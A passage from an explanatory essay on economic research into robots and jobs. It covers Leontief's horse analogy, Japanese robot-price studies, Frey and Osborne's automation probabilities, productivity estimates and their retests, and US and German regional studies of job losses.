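The United States had around 40,000 robots in 1990, by industry estimates. That was fewer than even Hunt and Hunt's low forecast, though they came far closer than the popular forecasters. If each robot eliminated two jobs, about 80,000 jobs were lost, but nobody counted the actual losses. The car industry employed about 800,000 people in 1990, close to its 1980 level but well below its 1978 level of a million.

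They were also right to distrust a method used by Robert Ayres and Steven Miller at Carnegie Mellon University, who asked firms what share of various jobs robots could do. Ayres and Miller received 16 replies and thought it conceivable that robots would replace almost all manufacturing operators by 2025. American factories still employed millions of production workers that year. Their method estimated what robots might be able to do, which is a poor guide to how soon firms will find robots worth paying for.

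### Leontief's horses

Wassily Leontief, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 1973, was more worried about the long run. In a September 1982 essay in Scientific American, he warned that the economy can suffer when workers displaced by machines have less to spend (Conversable Economist, *Automation and Job Loss*, 2016). In 1983 he predicted that human labour would lose its place as the most important factor of production, just as tractors had first reduced and then eliminated the role of horses in farming.

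The comparison with horses is a good reply to the claim that past experience guarantees future jobs. Horses had plenty of work through a century of new machinery, so a forecaster in 1900 could have made the same argument about them. They could still pull a plough after tractors arrived, but the work was no longer worth the cost of feeding and keeping them. A worker can likewise remain useful and still be unable to earn a living.

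Horses could do only a few kinds of work. In *The Race Between Man and Machine*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018) answer Leontief's comparison of workers to horses by arguing that people have a comparative advantage in new and more complex tasks. People can have this advantage even if machines are better at every task, as long as people are least far behind in the new ones. Railways replaced stagecoaches and cranes replaced dock workers, but these technologies also created work for engineers, machinists, repairmen and conductors. Acemoglu and Restrepo conclude that employment and labour's share of income can remain stable if people's advantage is large enough and new tasks keep appearing.

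Both conditions matter, because a comparative advantage does not guarantee a decent wage. A firm will not pay a worker more than it would cost to have a machine do the same work. The comparison with horses therefore holds for anyone who has only labour to sell and whose best remaining task can be done very cheaply by a machine.

The comparison with horses fails as a prediction of poverty, however, because people, unlike horses, can own machines and can vote to tax those who do. Leontief treated the problem as one of distribution, and thought that shorter working weeks had eased it in the past.

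### Leontief and Duchin's model

Leontief and his colleague Faye Duchin then tried to calculate how many workers the economy would need if computers and robots spread faster or slower. They used an input-output model, which combines a table of what each industry buys from every other industry with a table of how many workers in each occupation an industry needs per unit of output. If car makers replace some welders with robots, the economy needs fewer welders but more engineers to make robots, more steel for the robots and more people to make the steel. Leontief and Duchin changed the numbers in the tables to represent each rate of spread.

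In *The Future Impact of Automation on Workers* (1986), Leontief and Duchin concluded that automation would not cause dramatic unemployment by 2000 if the economy made the transition smoothly. In their fastest scenario, the United States would need over 20 million fewer workers in 2000, or roughly a tenth fewer, than it would with 1980 technology. Clerical workers would fall from about 18% of the workforce in 1978 to 11% in 2000.

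Unemployment averaged 4% in 2000, and about 38 million more Americans had jobs than in 1980. The clerical share fell, but only to about 14% on a slightly different classification. Leontief and Duchin were therefore right about unemployment and too pessimistic about office work. Nobody can check the figure of 20 million, because it relies on a comparison with a hypothetical United States that kept its 1980 technology. It also measures displacement rather than joblessness. Leontief and Duchin chose most of what consumers and the government would buy before running the model, so cheaper goods could not lead people to buy more.

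### What falling robot prices did in Japan

Japan has a longer record than the United States. Kawasaki Heavy Industries licensed the Unimate in 1968 and built its first robot a year later. Japanese factories installed robots rapidly throughout the 1980s, at least ten years before other countries did so on a similar scale. *Robots and Employment* (Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito, 2024), the most detailed study of this period, found that cheaper robots increased employment.

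To establish this, Adachi and colleagues looked for changes in robot prices that had little to do with demand in any one industry. Counting robots and jobs would not have been enough, because an industry with booming sales may buy robots and hire people at the same time, even if robots do nothing for employment. The researchers used a survey of Japanese robot makers from 1978 to 2017 that recorded the number and value of robots sold for each purpose.

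Welding robots became steadily cheaper, partly because manufacturers replaced hydraulic drives with electric motors, while assembly robots fell less in price. In the first years of the data, makers of cars and other transport equipment spent 46% of their robot budgets on welding robots and 7% on assembly robots. Makers of electrical machinery spent 3% on welding and 76% on assembly. Cheaper welding robots therefore saved car makers much more than electronics firms.

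Adachi and colleagues combined these differences into a robot price for each industry, using the initial spending shares as weights:

ln(industry's robot price) = sum over purposes of [initial spending share × ln(price of robots for that purpose)]

Adachi and colleagues compared 13 industries over eight five-year periods to see how employment changed when robot prices fell more in one industry than in another. For example, if welding robots become 20% cheaper, assembly robots 5% cheaper, and other prices stay the same, the robot price falls by about 10% for transport equipment and 4.5% for electrical machinery, because the two industries use different mixes of robots. If employment then grows faster in transport equipment, and nothing else explains the difference, cheaper robots are the likely cause. The researchers allowed for permanent differences between industries, changes common to all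 of them, and differences in workers' age and education, foreign trade and other technology.

| Effect of a 1% fall in robot prices | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Robots in use | +1.54% |
| Employment | +0.44% |
| Real output | +0.62% |
| Sales within Japan | +0.83% |
| Exports | no clear change |

The increase in output suggests that the productivity effect outweighed displacement. To check that demand for robots was not driving their prices, Adachi and colleagues also used the prices that Japanese robot makers charged abroad. The effect on employment was almost the same, at 0.41%. They still found an effect when they left out the two industries that bought most of the robots.

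The evidence is weaker for the 1980s than for the whole period. Excluding 2013 to 2017 halves the employment effect to 0.22%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. For 1983 to 2012, the effect disappears. Adachi and colleagues find the positive effect mainly in the later years, so their study does not establish that robots raised employment during Japan's robot boom.

Improvements in quality also complicate the estimate. A robot that does twice the work for the same money is effectively half the price. When Adachi and colleagues adjusted for this, a 1% fall in price raised employment by only 0.02 to 0.04%. The figure is smaller partly because adjusted prices fell much further than ordinary ones, which spreads the same rise in employment over a larger fall in price, but they accept that the adjustment also removes some of the original effect. The finding that cheaper robots raised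 employment is therefore more reliable than the estimate of how much.

Comparisons between industries also can't show whether Japan as a whole gained jobs, since growing industries may have hired people from the others. Adachi and colleagues also compared local areas and estimated that one more robot per 1,000 workers raised employment by about 1.9%, whereas Acemoglu and Restrepo had found that it fell by about 1.7% in the United States. But the local population rose by almost as much, and the share of people in work did not clearly change, so many of the additional workers had probably come from elsewhere in Japan or would otherwise have left the area.

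Average working hours fell by 1.9%, while hourly wages rose by 4%. On these estimates, robots left the total amount of work in an area almost unchanged, but more people shared it, at higher hourly pay. An earlier regional study by Adachi, Kainuma and colleagues (2019), which used the number of robots rather than their price, found more manufacturing employment but no clear relationship with total employment.

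### Whether Japan was a special case

If Japanese car makers used cheaper robots to win foreign customers, the job losses may have occurred in Detroit. This is a serious possibility, because exports made up 38% of the output of Japan's transport equipment industry in 1987. Adachi and colleagues found no sign that cheaper robots raised exports, but their estimate is too imprecise to rule out a rise of as much as 0.5% for each 1% fall in robot prices. The increase in domestic sales is larger and much more certain, so exports were probably not the main reason for the growth in employment.

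RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, notes that Japan was also unusual because it made its own robots. But robot factories had too few jobs to change the estimated effect on employment, which stayed at 0.44% when Adachi and colleagues excluded those jobs.

Lifetime employment better explains why Japan adopted robots so early. Large Japanese firms expected to keep workers until retirement, moved them between jobs and paid bonuses that rose with profits. Most unions represented everyone in a company rather than a single occupation, so a welder who moved to another department stayed in the same union. One early Kawasaki welding line did the work of ten experienced welders on each of two shifts, but it took over a hard, dirty and dangerous job without putting the welders out of work. Managers at three robot makers told Adachi and colleagues that this was why Japanese firms had adopted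 robots first. Robot makers are not neutral sources, but NUMMI's promise to avoid layoffs relied on the same reasoning.

Job security can explain why workers accepted robots and why firms didn't dismiss people at once. It does not explain as well why employment grew faster where robots became cheaper. Nearly all the original workers retired over those four decades, so a company that needed fewer people could have stopped replacing them.

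## 1993 to 2018: new forecasts of job loss and the first productivity estimates

Americans worried less about automation during the long 1990s boom, but the fear returned after the 2008 financial crisis. Unemployment reached 10% in October 2009 and was still above 7% four years later, although output had passed its pre-crisis peak. *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) noted that some economists thought computer-controlled machines might explain why growth was creating so few jobs. The paper cited a survey in which 44% of the firms that had cut staff since the crisis had used automation to do it.

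Machines had also begun to do things that experts had thought they could not. In 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane had used a left turn across oncoming traffic as an example of a task too complicated to reduce to rules. In 2010 Google announced that it had several self-driving Toyotas. Until then most economists had assumed that computers could take over only routine tasks, for which a programmer can write out every step. Such tasks were common in middle-wage factory and office jobs, which helped explain why employment had grown mainly in better-paid and worse-paid work. Software that learns from examples could also do tasks that nobody knew how to write down, so it seemed that many more jobs could be automated.

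### How Frey and Osborne rated 702 occupations

Carl Benedikt Frey, an economist, and Michael Osborne, an engineer, both at Oxford, tried to estimate how many jobs machines could take over. They thought machines were still poor at handling irregular objects in cluttered places, having original ideas and dealing with people. To measure how much each occupation depends on these abilities, they used nine ratings from O\*NET, a US Labor Department database. The rating for manual dexterity, for instance, runs from screwing in a light bulb to performing open-heart surgery.

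Together with machine-learning researchers, they then read the job descriptions of 70 occupations. They marked an occupation 1 if the best existing equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and 0 if it could not. They chose the 70 occupations about which they felt surest. A classifier, a program that learns from examples how to sort cases, worked out how the nine ratings related to the marks. It gave each of 702 occupations a score *f*, which it converted into a probability:

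*P* = 1/(1 + e^(−*f*))

A score of 0 means a probability of 50%, and a score of 2 means 88%. If an occupation resembles none of the 70 examples, its score stays close to 0, so a probability near 50% can result from a lack of similar examples.

Frey and Osborne tested the classifier by training it on half of the 70 occupations and checking it on the other half, with a hundred different splits. Given one occupation marked 1 and another marked 0, it ranked them correctly about 89% of the time. This is good evidence that the researchers had marked occupations consistently, but because the test compared the classifier only with their own opinions, it is no evidence that they were right about what machines could do. They had also felt less sure about the other 632 occupations.

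### What "47% of US employment at risk" meant

Frey and Osborne called an occupation high-risk if its probability of automation was above 70%. These occupations accounted for 47% of the jobs in their data, about 65 million. Another 19% of jobs were at medium risk, and 33% were at low risk, with probabilities below 30%. The 47% figure includes every worker in an occupation rated 71% but none in an occupation rated 69%.

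Frey and Osborne wrote, "We make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated," but newspapers often reported their figure as a forecast that nearly half of all jobs would disappear. Their estimate left out wages, the price of machines, regulation, public resistance and any new jobs. Ayres and Miller's similar survey of robots had shown in the 1980s that employing a person may still be cheaper even when a machine can do the task.

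They were vaguer about timing, writing that the jobs were potentially automatable "over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two", and suggested reading the probabilities as a rough timeline. They expected most transport, office and factory workers to be replaced first. Progress would then slow until engineers built more dexterous robots, and creative and social work would be automated last. Part of this order has proved wrong, since programs that write and draw well arrived before robots that could tidy an ordinary house.

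### From whole occupations to tasks

Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn replied in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (2016) that people with the same job title do different tasks. Frey and Osborne had given retail salespeople a 92% probability of automation, but only 4% of them did their jobs with neither teamwork nor face-to-face contact. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn used a survey of individual workers' tasks in 21 countries to estimate how Frey and Osborne's ratings varied with these tasks, then gave each worker a separate probability. With the same 70% cut-off, only 9% of jobs were at high risk, both in the United States and on average across the 21 countries.

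Much of the gap between 47% and 9% can come from the cut-off. In an occupation with 100 workers and a rating of 72%, Frey and Osborne would count all 100 as high-risk. If 40 of them do mostly routine work and have a probability of 90%, while the other 60 have a probability of 60%, the average is still 72% but only 40 people are above the cut-off. Estimates from rough survey answers also tend to bunch in the middle, below the cut-off. The lower figure is a better guide to how many whole jobs a machine could take over, but it doesn't show that machines are less capable than Frey and Osborne believed, because both estimates are based on the same 70 judgments.

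David Autor, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made a different objection in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (2015). He argued that forecasters count the tasks that machines take over and forget that machines make the remaining tasks more valuable. For example, a builder with a digger still has to know where to dig, and that knowledge is worth more when digging is fast. His best-known example was the cash machine. The United States had about 400,000 of them by 2010, four times as many as in 1995, yet the number of bank tellers had risen slightly since 1980, to about 550,000. Each branch needed fewer tellers, so banks could afford to open more branches, and tellers spent more time selling services.

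Autor did not think this would help everyone. If almost anybody can do the remaining task, competition for the work will hold down its pay. If customers want little more of the product, employment will fall. The later decline in teller jobs showed the limits of his argument. Once customers could bank by phone, banks closed branches, and by 2023 only about 350,000 tellers were left.

### Employment since the forecasts

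According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the number of Americans in work rose from 139 million in 2010 to more than 160 million in early 2026, and unemployment fell from 9.6% to a little over 4%. The share of people aged 25 to 54 with a job, which population ageing hardly affects, rose from 75% to more than 80%. Anyone who read the 47% as a forecast of mass unemployment within a decade was wrong. Frey and Osborne's actual claim was about what machines could do, and employment figures are weaker evidence of that.

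Employment fell in some of the occupations that Frey and Osborne thought likely to be automated, but not in others. They gave telemarketers a 99% chance of automation, and the number of telemarketers fell by more than half between 2013 and 2023, though call-blocking and foreign call centres probably contributed. They gave lorry drivers a 79% chance, but the number of heavy-lorry drivers grew from about 1.6 million to 2 million. They also wrote in 2013 that self-service technology had already "largely" replaced the work of cashiers, but American shops and restaurants employed about 3.3 million cashiers that year and about as many ten years later.

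Ratings of this kind do help somewhat in predicting which jobs will grow. In *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021), Alexandre Georgieff and Anna Milanez used a later set of ratings to compare employment growth across occupations in 21 countries between 2012 and 2019. Employment grew by 18% in low-risk occupations and by only 6% in high-risk ones, though most high-risk jobs were not disappearing.

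### Graetz and Michaels's estimate

Frey and Osborne had no data on the new machines' effects because few firms had bought them yet. But industrial robots had been in factories for decades, and in *Robots at Work*, Graetz and Michaels (2018) produced the first estimate of how these robots affected productivity across many countries. They combined the International Federation of Robotics' counts of robots with data on output, hours and wages for 14 industries in 17 countries from 1993 to 2007.

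They measured robots per million hours worked. Bekhtiar, Bittschi and Sellner (2021), in *Robots at Work?*, a re-examination of the study, give the averages across countries:

| Industry | Robots per million hours, 1993 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Transport equipment | 5.36 | 13.42 |
| Chemicals | 1.16 | 4.50 |
| Metal | 2.37 | 4.04 |
| Electronics | 0.95 | 2.26 |
| Textiles | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| Education and research | 0.02 | 0.08 |
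| Construction | 0.01 | 0.03 |

If a full-time worker works 1,700 hours a year, the 13.42 robots per million hours in transport equipment equals about 230 robots per 10,000 workers.

Productivity grew faster where the number of robots grew faster but, as in the Japanese data, this may have been because booming industries bought more robots. Graetz and Michaels therefore looked for something that predicted which industries bought robots but was unrelated to how well those industries were doing at the time. They used the kind of work that American industries did in 1980, when robots were rare.

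One of their two measures was "replaceable hours", the share of an industry's working hours in 1980 spent in occupations that robots later took over, such as welding or painting. The other was "reaching and handling", or how much of the industry's work involved these movements, which robot arms do well. The researchers used these measures, which economists call instruments, to predict each industry's robot adoption from its work in 1980. They then tested whether productivity grew faster where predicted adoption was higher. This method gives the right answer only if the work people did in 1980 affected later productivity solely through robots.

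Graetz and Michaels calculated that without the increase in robots, labour productivity in 2007 would have been about 5.1% lower. That is about 0.36 percentage points a year over 14 years, or 16% of labour productivity growth over the period, according to Brookings' *Robots are infiltrating the growth statistics*. Robots were only 2.25% of the industries' assets, so this was a large return. Prices fell in the industries that adopted more robots, and average wages rose slightly. Total hours of work did not fall significantly, but the share worked by low-skilled workers did fall.

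### The retest on industries that use robots

Each instrument has one value per industry, the same in every country. The study therefore relies on a comparison of 14 industries, four of which, including education and construction, used almost no robots. Factories differ from schools and building sites in many other ways, such as facing more foreign competition and being able to standardise work more easily. If productivity grew faster in factories for such reasons, the estimated effect of robots would include the difference.

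Bekhtiar and colleagues tested this by repeating the analysis with only manufacturing and mining, the ten industries where robots were spreading most. They also accounted for imports and workers' ages. Like Graetz and Michaels, they ranked every industry in every country by how much its robot use had grown. The table shows the estimated effect over 14 years of moving up ten places in a ranking of a hundred, with replaceable hours as the instrument.

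| Outcome | All 14 industries | Ten industries that use robots |
|---|---|---|
| Labour productivity | +13% | +6% |
| Prices | −8% | −5%, not significant |
| Hours worked | −7% | +6%, not significant |
| Average wages | +0.5%, not significant | −0.5% |
| Low-skilled share of hours | −1.4 points | −0.1 points, not significant |

Robots still raise productivity in the smaller sample, but only about half as much. For the economy as a whole, Bekhtiar and colleagues put the gain by 2007 at about 3.5%, or 0.25 percentage points a year, instead of 5.1%.

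The results for workers are much less certain. Robots appear to reduce work when manufacturing and mining, where hours fell by about 16%, are compared with the other industries, where hours rose by 2%. But among the industries that used robots, hours fell less where adoption was faster, though this could be chance. The loss for low-skilled workers nearly disappears, and there are signs, which vary with the method, that middle-skilled workers lost instead. Average wages fell slightly. Like the Japanese comparison of industries, these results cannot show what happened to employment in the whole economy.

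Reaching and handling was a poor instrument. Across all 14 industries, those that did more of it in 1980 later adopted more robots, as Graetz and Michaels expected. Within manufacturing, however, industries that did more of it adopted fewer robots. The resulting estimate implies that robots lowered productivity, which is hard to believe and could easily be due to chance. Only the replaceable-hours instrument gives real support to the finding.

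### Robot counts and diminishing gains

All these estimates depend on how well the number of robots measures the work they do. A small arm that places chips counts the same as a large one that lifts car bodies, and a robot from 2007 counts the same as a less capable one from 1993. Graetz and Michaels had to estimate the number of robots in use from yearly deliveries and an assumption about how fast robots wear out. Japan, which had more robots than any other country, is not among the 17 countries they studied.

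Their use of rankings is another problem, because robot use barely changed in about three quarters of the country-industry pairs. Ranking prevents a few car industries from dominating the result, but it also turns tiny differences between, say, construction and farming into gaps of several places. Bekhtiar and colleagues still found smaller productivity effects in the smaller sample when they measured robots in other ways, so the ranking is not the main reason for the drop.

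Graetz and Michaels also found some evidence that each additional robot added less to productivity than the one before. They warned in Robohub's *Estimating the impact of robots on productivity and employment* that robots were therefore no "panacea for growth". Firms have good reason to start with the tasks where a robot saves the most. Car makers started with welding and painting, and had much more trouble automating assembly.

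Schneider (2025), in *Do robots boost productivity?*, collected 1,849 estimates from 85 studies and also found diminishing gains. He concluded that robots had so far given productivity "at best, a small boost". Much of the apparent benefit in the literature came from publication bias, the tendency of researchers and journals to publish positive results more often than weak ones. Schneider works for VDMA, the German machinery makers' association, which has no obvious interest in finding that robots raise productivity only slightly.

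Productivity statistics seem to support the same conclusion. American output per hour grew by about 3% a year between 1995 and 2004 and by about half that from 2005 to 2019. Growth also slowed in most other rich countries, while the number of robots kept rising. This doesn't prove that robots failed to raise productivity, because even Graetz and Michaels estimated that they added only about a third of a percentage point to annual growth, and a slowdown elsewhere could easily hide a gain of that size.

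Workers who leave a factory can also pull down average productivity if their new jobs are less productive. Suppose 100 people each produce $100 an hour, and robots then allow 80 of them to produce the same total. Output per hour at the factory rises by 25%. If the other 20 find service jobs in which they produce $40 an hour, the average for all 100 people rises by only 8%. Schneider describes a study of 260 European regions in which Roberta Capello and co-authors found no effect of robots on productivity between 2013 and 2017, and attributed this to workers moving into less productive jobs.

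Another possibility is that the gains are late. Firms have to reorganise production and train people before robots raise productivity, as General Motors learned at Hamtramck, and Schneider cites Chinese evidence that productivity first falls and later rises as robot use grows. But Derick Almeida and Tiago Sequeira, using data up to 2017, found smaller gains after 2008 than before. If delay were the main problem, gains from the robots of the 1990s should have been arriving by then.

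### So-so automation

Acemoglu and Restrepo use the term "so-so technologies" for machines that are just good enough to replace workers but save little money. The robot in the first section that made parts for 24 cents, when a worker made them for 25, is an example. The gain for the whole economy from automating a task is roughly:

gain in productivity ≈ the task's share of all costs × the fraction of its cost that the machine saves

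If the automated tasks make up 5% of costs and machines do them 30% more cheaply, productivity rises by about 1.5%. If the machines save only 2%, it rises by 0.1%, though people lose the same tasks. Self-service checkouts may also bring only a small productivity gain, because the shop saves a cashier's time but customers do the scanning and thefts increase.

On Graetz and Michaels's figures, the average robot installed between 1993 and 2007 was much better than so-so, since productivity rose substantially and prices fell. The retest makes these findings less certain, especially the fall in prices. Later robots may be closer to so-so if firms had already automated the tasks with the largest savings, which Schneider mentions as one explanation for the diminishing gains. Testing this directly would require comparing the cost of each task before and after a robot took it over, which nobody has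 done.

A so-so machine can also result from a tax system that favours equipment over wages. A firm might then buy a robot that costs slightly more than a worker before tax, and the country would lose the job and a little output.

### The robot industry's reading

In its August 2026 position paper, the International Federation of Robotics relies heavily on Graetz and Michaels, calling their study "the key reference" on productivity. The federation correctly reports that robots raised productivity by increasing output and not by significantly reducing hours, but other parts of its account are less accurate.

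The federation writes that robots accounted for 10% of GDP growth in "17 European nations", but three of the 17 countries, Australia, South Korea and the United States, are outside Europe. The 10% seems to come from the 2015 version of the study, in which Graetz and Michaels calculated that robots had added 0.37 percentage points a year to countries' growth. The abstract of the published version gives a figure only for labour productivity.

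Robots added about 5 percentage points to productivity in 14 years, roughly a quarter of the 21 or so points that steam power added in Britain between 1850 and 1910. The federation also says that robots matched steam's effect in a quarter of the time, but only the yearly rates are similar, at about 0.35 points each.

The federation also writes, citing a consultancy's report, that one more robot per million hours worked goes with a 0.04% rise in labour productivity. This can hardly be right, because at that rate even the huge increase in robot density in the car and transport equipment industry would have raised productivity there by only 0.3% in 14 years. The consultancy may have meant a 1% increase in robot density.

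The federation's description of the study leaves out low-skilled workers' losses and the diminishing gains. It also doesn't mention the retest by Bekhtiar and colleagues, which had appeared in the *Journal of Applied Econometrics* two years earlier. Its reference list includes a paper on wages that Schneider co-wrote but not his less favorable study of productivity, although a VDMA company compiles the federation's robot statistics.

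The federation makes a stronger case when it criticises forecasts like Frey and Osborne's for treating occupations as uniform and for assuming that firms will automate whatever they can. But it is too dismissive when it sees "no reason to believe" that artificial intelligence will change the effect of robots on employment, because Graetz and Michaels's data end in 2007, when robots mostly repeated programmed movements.

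It also describes American research on jobs as mixed. Acemoglu et al. (2025) conclude that studies of whole industries typically find that employment and wages fall. Their main examples compare local areas in the United States and Germany. In Germany, new jobs outside manufacturing made up for the lost factory jobs.

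## 2017 to 2023: what happened to towns and regions that gained robots

Comparisons between industries leave out displaced workers who find jobs elsewhere and local shops that lose those workers' business. In 2017, economists therefore began to compare whole towns and regions.

*Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) compared the 722 commuting zones that cover the continental United States. A commuting zone is a group of counties where most people both live and work. The International Federation of Robotics counts robots by country and industry, but nobody counts them by town, so the researchers had to predict how many each area had gained.

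### How to predict an area's robots

They began with 19 industries and calculated how many robots each had added between 1993 and 2007 for every worker it employed in 1990. An industry that grows would add some robots even if it automated nothing new, so they subtracted those:

robots added per worker = (increase in robots − growth of output × robots at the start) ÷ workers in 1990

Suppose an industry with 10,000 workers goes from 100 robots to 300 while its output grows by 20%. Twenty of the new robots only match the growth in output, which leaves 180, or 18 per thousand workers. In practice, this correction for output growth hardly matters, because most industries had very few robots in 1993.

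The researchers then combined these figures according to the kinds of work people did in each area:

exposure of an area = sum over industries of [industry's share of the area's jobs in 1970 × robots added per 1,000 workers in that industry]

They used the jobs of 1970 because robots could already have changed an area's mix of industries by 1990. Two invented towns show how the formula works:

| Industry | Robots added per 1,000 workers | Share of jobs in the car town | Share of jobs in the college town |
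|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 50 | 10% | 0% |
| Food | 4 | 5% | 5% |
| Everything else | 0 | 85% | 95% |

The car town's exposure is 10% × 50 + 5% × 4, or 5.2 robots per thousand workers. The college town's is only 0.2. Suppose the employment rate, the share of the population with a job, then rises by 3 points in the college town and by 1 point in the car town. The car town has 5 more robots per thousand workers and has fallen 2 points behind, a loss of 0.4 points for each additional robot per thousand workers. The method measures whether areas with more robots fell behind the others, so it can show a loss even when employment grew in both towns, as it did here.

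With 722 areas, Acemoglu and Restrepo could also allow for differences in age, education, ethnicity, the size of the manufacturing sector, Chinese imports and the number of routine jobs. Their exposure measure is still a prediction that assumes a car plant in Ohio adds robots at the same rate as car plants in general. To check it, they looked at where robot integrators, the firms that install and program robots, were located and found more of these firms in areas with high exposure.

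### Why they used European robots

American firms may buy robots for reasons that also affect employment. If a union won a large pay rise, for example, car makers might respond by automating and moving work elsewhere. A recession in Detroit would also affect hiring and investment. To separate the effect of robots from these other causes, Acemoglu and Restrepo used the number of robots added in each industry in Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden, which were ahead of the United States in adopting them. They left out Germany because it was too far ahead to be a good guide. A better welding robot appeals to car makers in both Italy and the United States, but a recession in Detroit gives an Italian car maker no reason to buy one.

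European adoption is the instrument here, just as the work people did in 1980 was in Graetz and Michaels's study. One more robot per thousand workers on the European measure went with 1.15 more on the American measure and with an employment rate 0.448 points lower. Dividing one by the other gives the effect of an American robot:

−0.448 ÷ 1.15 = −0.39 percentage points

The same calculation for hourly wages gives −0.884 ÷ 1.15, or a fall of 0.77%. The American robot data are rougher than the European data. Figures for each American industry begin only in 2004, so the researchers scaled up the growth from 2004 to 2007 to cover the whole period.

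### What happened in the American areas

The United States went from about 0.4 robots per thousand workers in the early 1990s to 1.4 in the late 2000s, so the average area gained roughly one robot per thousand workers. The gap in exposure between Omaha, where it was low, and Pittsburgh, where it was fairly high, was also one robot per thousand workers. Detroit had about nine more per thousand than West Palm Beach, Florida.

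The figure of six jobs lost per robot comes from the fall of 0.39 percentage points in the employment rate. Factories accounted for about a third of the loss. Most of the rest was in construction, shops and personal services, whose customers had less to spend. Men lost more jobs than women, mainly in factories, while most of the jobs women lost were elsewhere.

About three quarters of the additional people without jobs stopped looking for work, so the unemployment rate would not have counted them. More people claimed retirement and disability benefits, and house prices fell. Wages fell mainly in the bottom third of the pay scale, but among workers without a college degree they also fell much higher up the scale. Workers with advanced degrees did not gain, which surprised the researchers because computers had usually helped such workers.

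The published version of *Robots and Jobs* contains several estimates, which are easy to confuse with each other or with those in the working paper (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2017).

| Effect of one more robot per 1,000 workers | Employment rate | Hourly wages | Jobs per robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 working paper | −0.18 to −0.34 points | −0.25% to −0.5% | |
| Published, exposed areas relative to others, 1990 to 2007 | −0.39 points | −0.77% | −6 |
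| Published, whole country, 1990 to 2007 | −0.2 points | −0.42% | −3.3 |
| Published, exposed areas relative to others, 1990 to 2014 | −0.25 points | −1.13% | −4 |
| Published, whole country, 1990 to 2014 | −0.15 points | −0.67% | −2.3 |

Later texts often quote the 2017 ranges for losses in employment and wages. The published national figures are near the bottom of the range for employment and near the top for wages, so quoting the ranges is likely to exaggerate the loss of jobs and understate the loss of pay.

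When the researchers extended the period to 2014, the effect on employment shrank and the effect on wages grew. They suggest that employers in the exposed areas rehired some people as pay continued to fall.

### From a local estimate to a national one

Comparing areas cannot reveal a benefit that reaches all of them equally. Suppose cheaper cars raise the employment rate by half a point in both towns. The gap between the towns is still 2 points, and the comparison gives the same answer as before. The national effect therefore has two parts:

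national effect = effect on exposed areas relative to others + effect common to all areas

The local estimate is −0.39 points and the national one is −0.2, so the effect common to all areas must be a gain of about 0.19 points. This gain comes from a model, not the data on towns. In the model, areas trade with each other and households nationwide share the profits from robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo took most of the model's numbers from other research. They assumed, for instance, that robots do a task about 30% more cheaply than people and that one robot does the work of three people.

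The researchers still had to set two numbers in the model, which measure how readily people give up work when wages fall and how hard it is for an area to obtain more robot services. They chose values that reproduced the local losses of 0.39 points and 0.77%, then used the model to calculate what happened to the country as a whole. With these values, the model also predicted that the use of robots would rise by 136%, close to the actual 139%, which is some evidence that the values are realistic.

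The national estimate changed little with other plausible numbers in the model. But that checks only the numbers, not the model itself, and a model in which robots led to new kinds of work could give a different estimate.

The national loss is about 400,000 jobs by 2007, or roughly 0.3% of employment, though the effect is much more severe in Detroit than in the country as a whole. In the same model, income from capital rises by 1.87% while wages fall by 0.42%, so the labour share also falls.

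Acemoglu and Restrepo also calculated the effects of the more aggressive of two Boston Consulting Group scenarios, in which the world's stock of robots would quadruple between 2015 and 2025. The United States would gain 5.25 robots per thousand workers, and its employment rate would be 1 percentage point lower. The world's stock roughly tripled, but the United States gained far fewer robots than the scenario assumed, so the prediction has not been properly tested. By the study's conversion, 5.25 robots per thousand workers is about 630,000 additional robots. Ten years of installations at the American pace of 2025 would have added only 385,000, even if none had worn out.

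### Germany: factory jobs lost and service jobs gained

In *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021) applied nearly the same method to 402 German counties between 1994 and 2014. They predicted each county's robots from German adoption in 25 industries, and used adoption in seven other European countries as the instrument. The average county gained 4.6 robots per thousand workers, several times the American figure. Wolfsburg, home of Volkswagen, was among the three counties that gained the most.

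| Part of the local economy | Jobs per additional robot |
|---|---|
| Manufacturing | −1.7 |
| Everything else | +2.0 |
| Total | +0.3 |

Each robot eliminated an estimated 1.7 to 2.0 manufacturing jobs, depending on which other factors the researchers controlled for. This is why people often say that a German robot replaces two workers.

The estimate for total employment is more reliable than the separate estimates for manufacturing and services. Counties with similar industries tend to have good and bad years together, so the 402 counties provide less evidence than 402 independent cases would. Once Dauth and colleagues allowed for this, neither the loss in manufacturing nor the gain in services was clearly different from zero. The results for total employment are compatible with anything from a loss of about two jobs per robot to a gain of two and a half. A more conventional calculation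 widens that range to between a loss of four and a gain of four and a half. Either way, a loss of six jobs per robot, as in the United States, is very unlikely.

Nearly all the new jobs were in business services, such as cleaning, security and information technology, and hardly any were in restaurants or hairdressing. German firms were also outsourcing more business services during those years. When a car maker replaces its own cleaners with a cleaning company, the statistics show fewer manufacturing jobs and more service jobs, even if the number of cleaners stays the same. Dauth and colleagues think automation may have encouraged such outsourcing. If it did, robots displaced fewer people and created fewer new jobs than the table implies, but the effect on total employment would be the same.

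### Who lost the German factory jobs

Dauth and colleagues used social security records to follow people from job to job. People already working in manufacturing in 1994 were more likely to stay at their original plant if they lived in a county that gained many robots. About three quarters of this increase came from people who stayed at the plant but changed occupation, usually to better-paid, less routine work.

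More than half of the lost jobs would have gone to young people entering the labour market. Rather than dismiss staff, firms mostly hired fewer newcomers, as Hunt and Hunt had expected American firms to do in the 1980s. Young people in these counties started in services instead. They were more likely to go to university and less likely to do an apprenticeship, so it is unclear whether they ended up worse off.

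Workers who had to leave their plant found it harder to get another manufacturing job, and their earnings suffered. The researchers compared workers in industries that added many robots with workers in industries that added few (the 75th and 25th percentiles). Over twenty years, their total earnings differed by only about 9% of one year's pay, which could easily be due to chance. For machine operators, however, whose work the robots took over, the loss was about 41% of a year's pay.

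### Six European countries, and the United States after 2005

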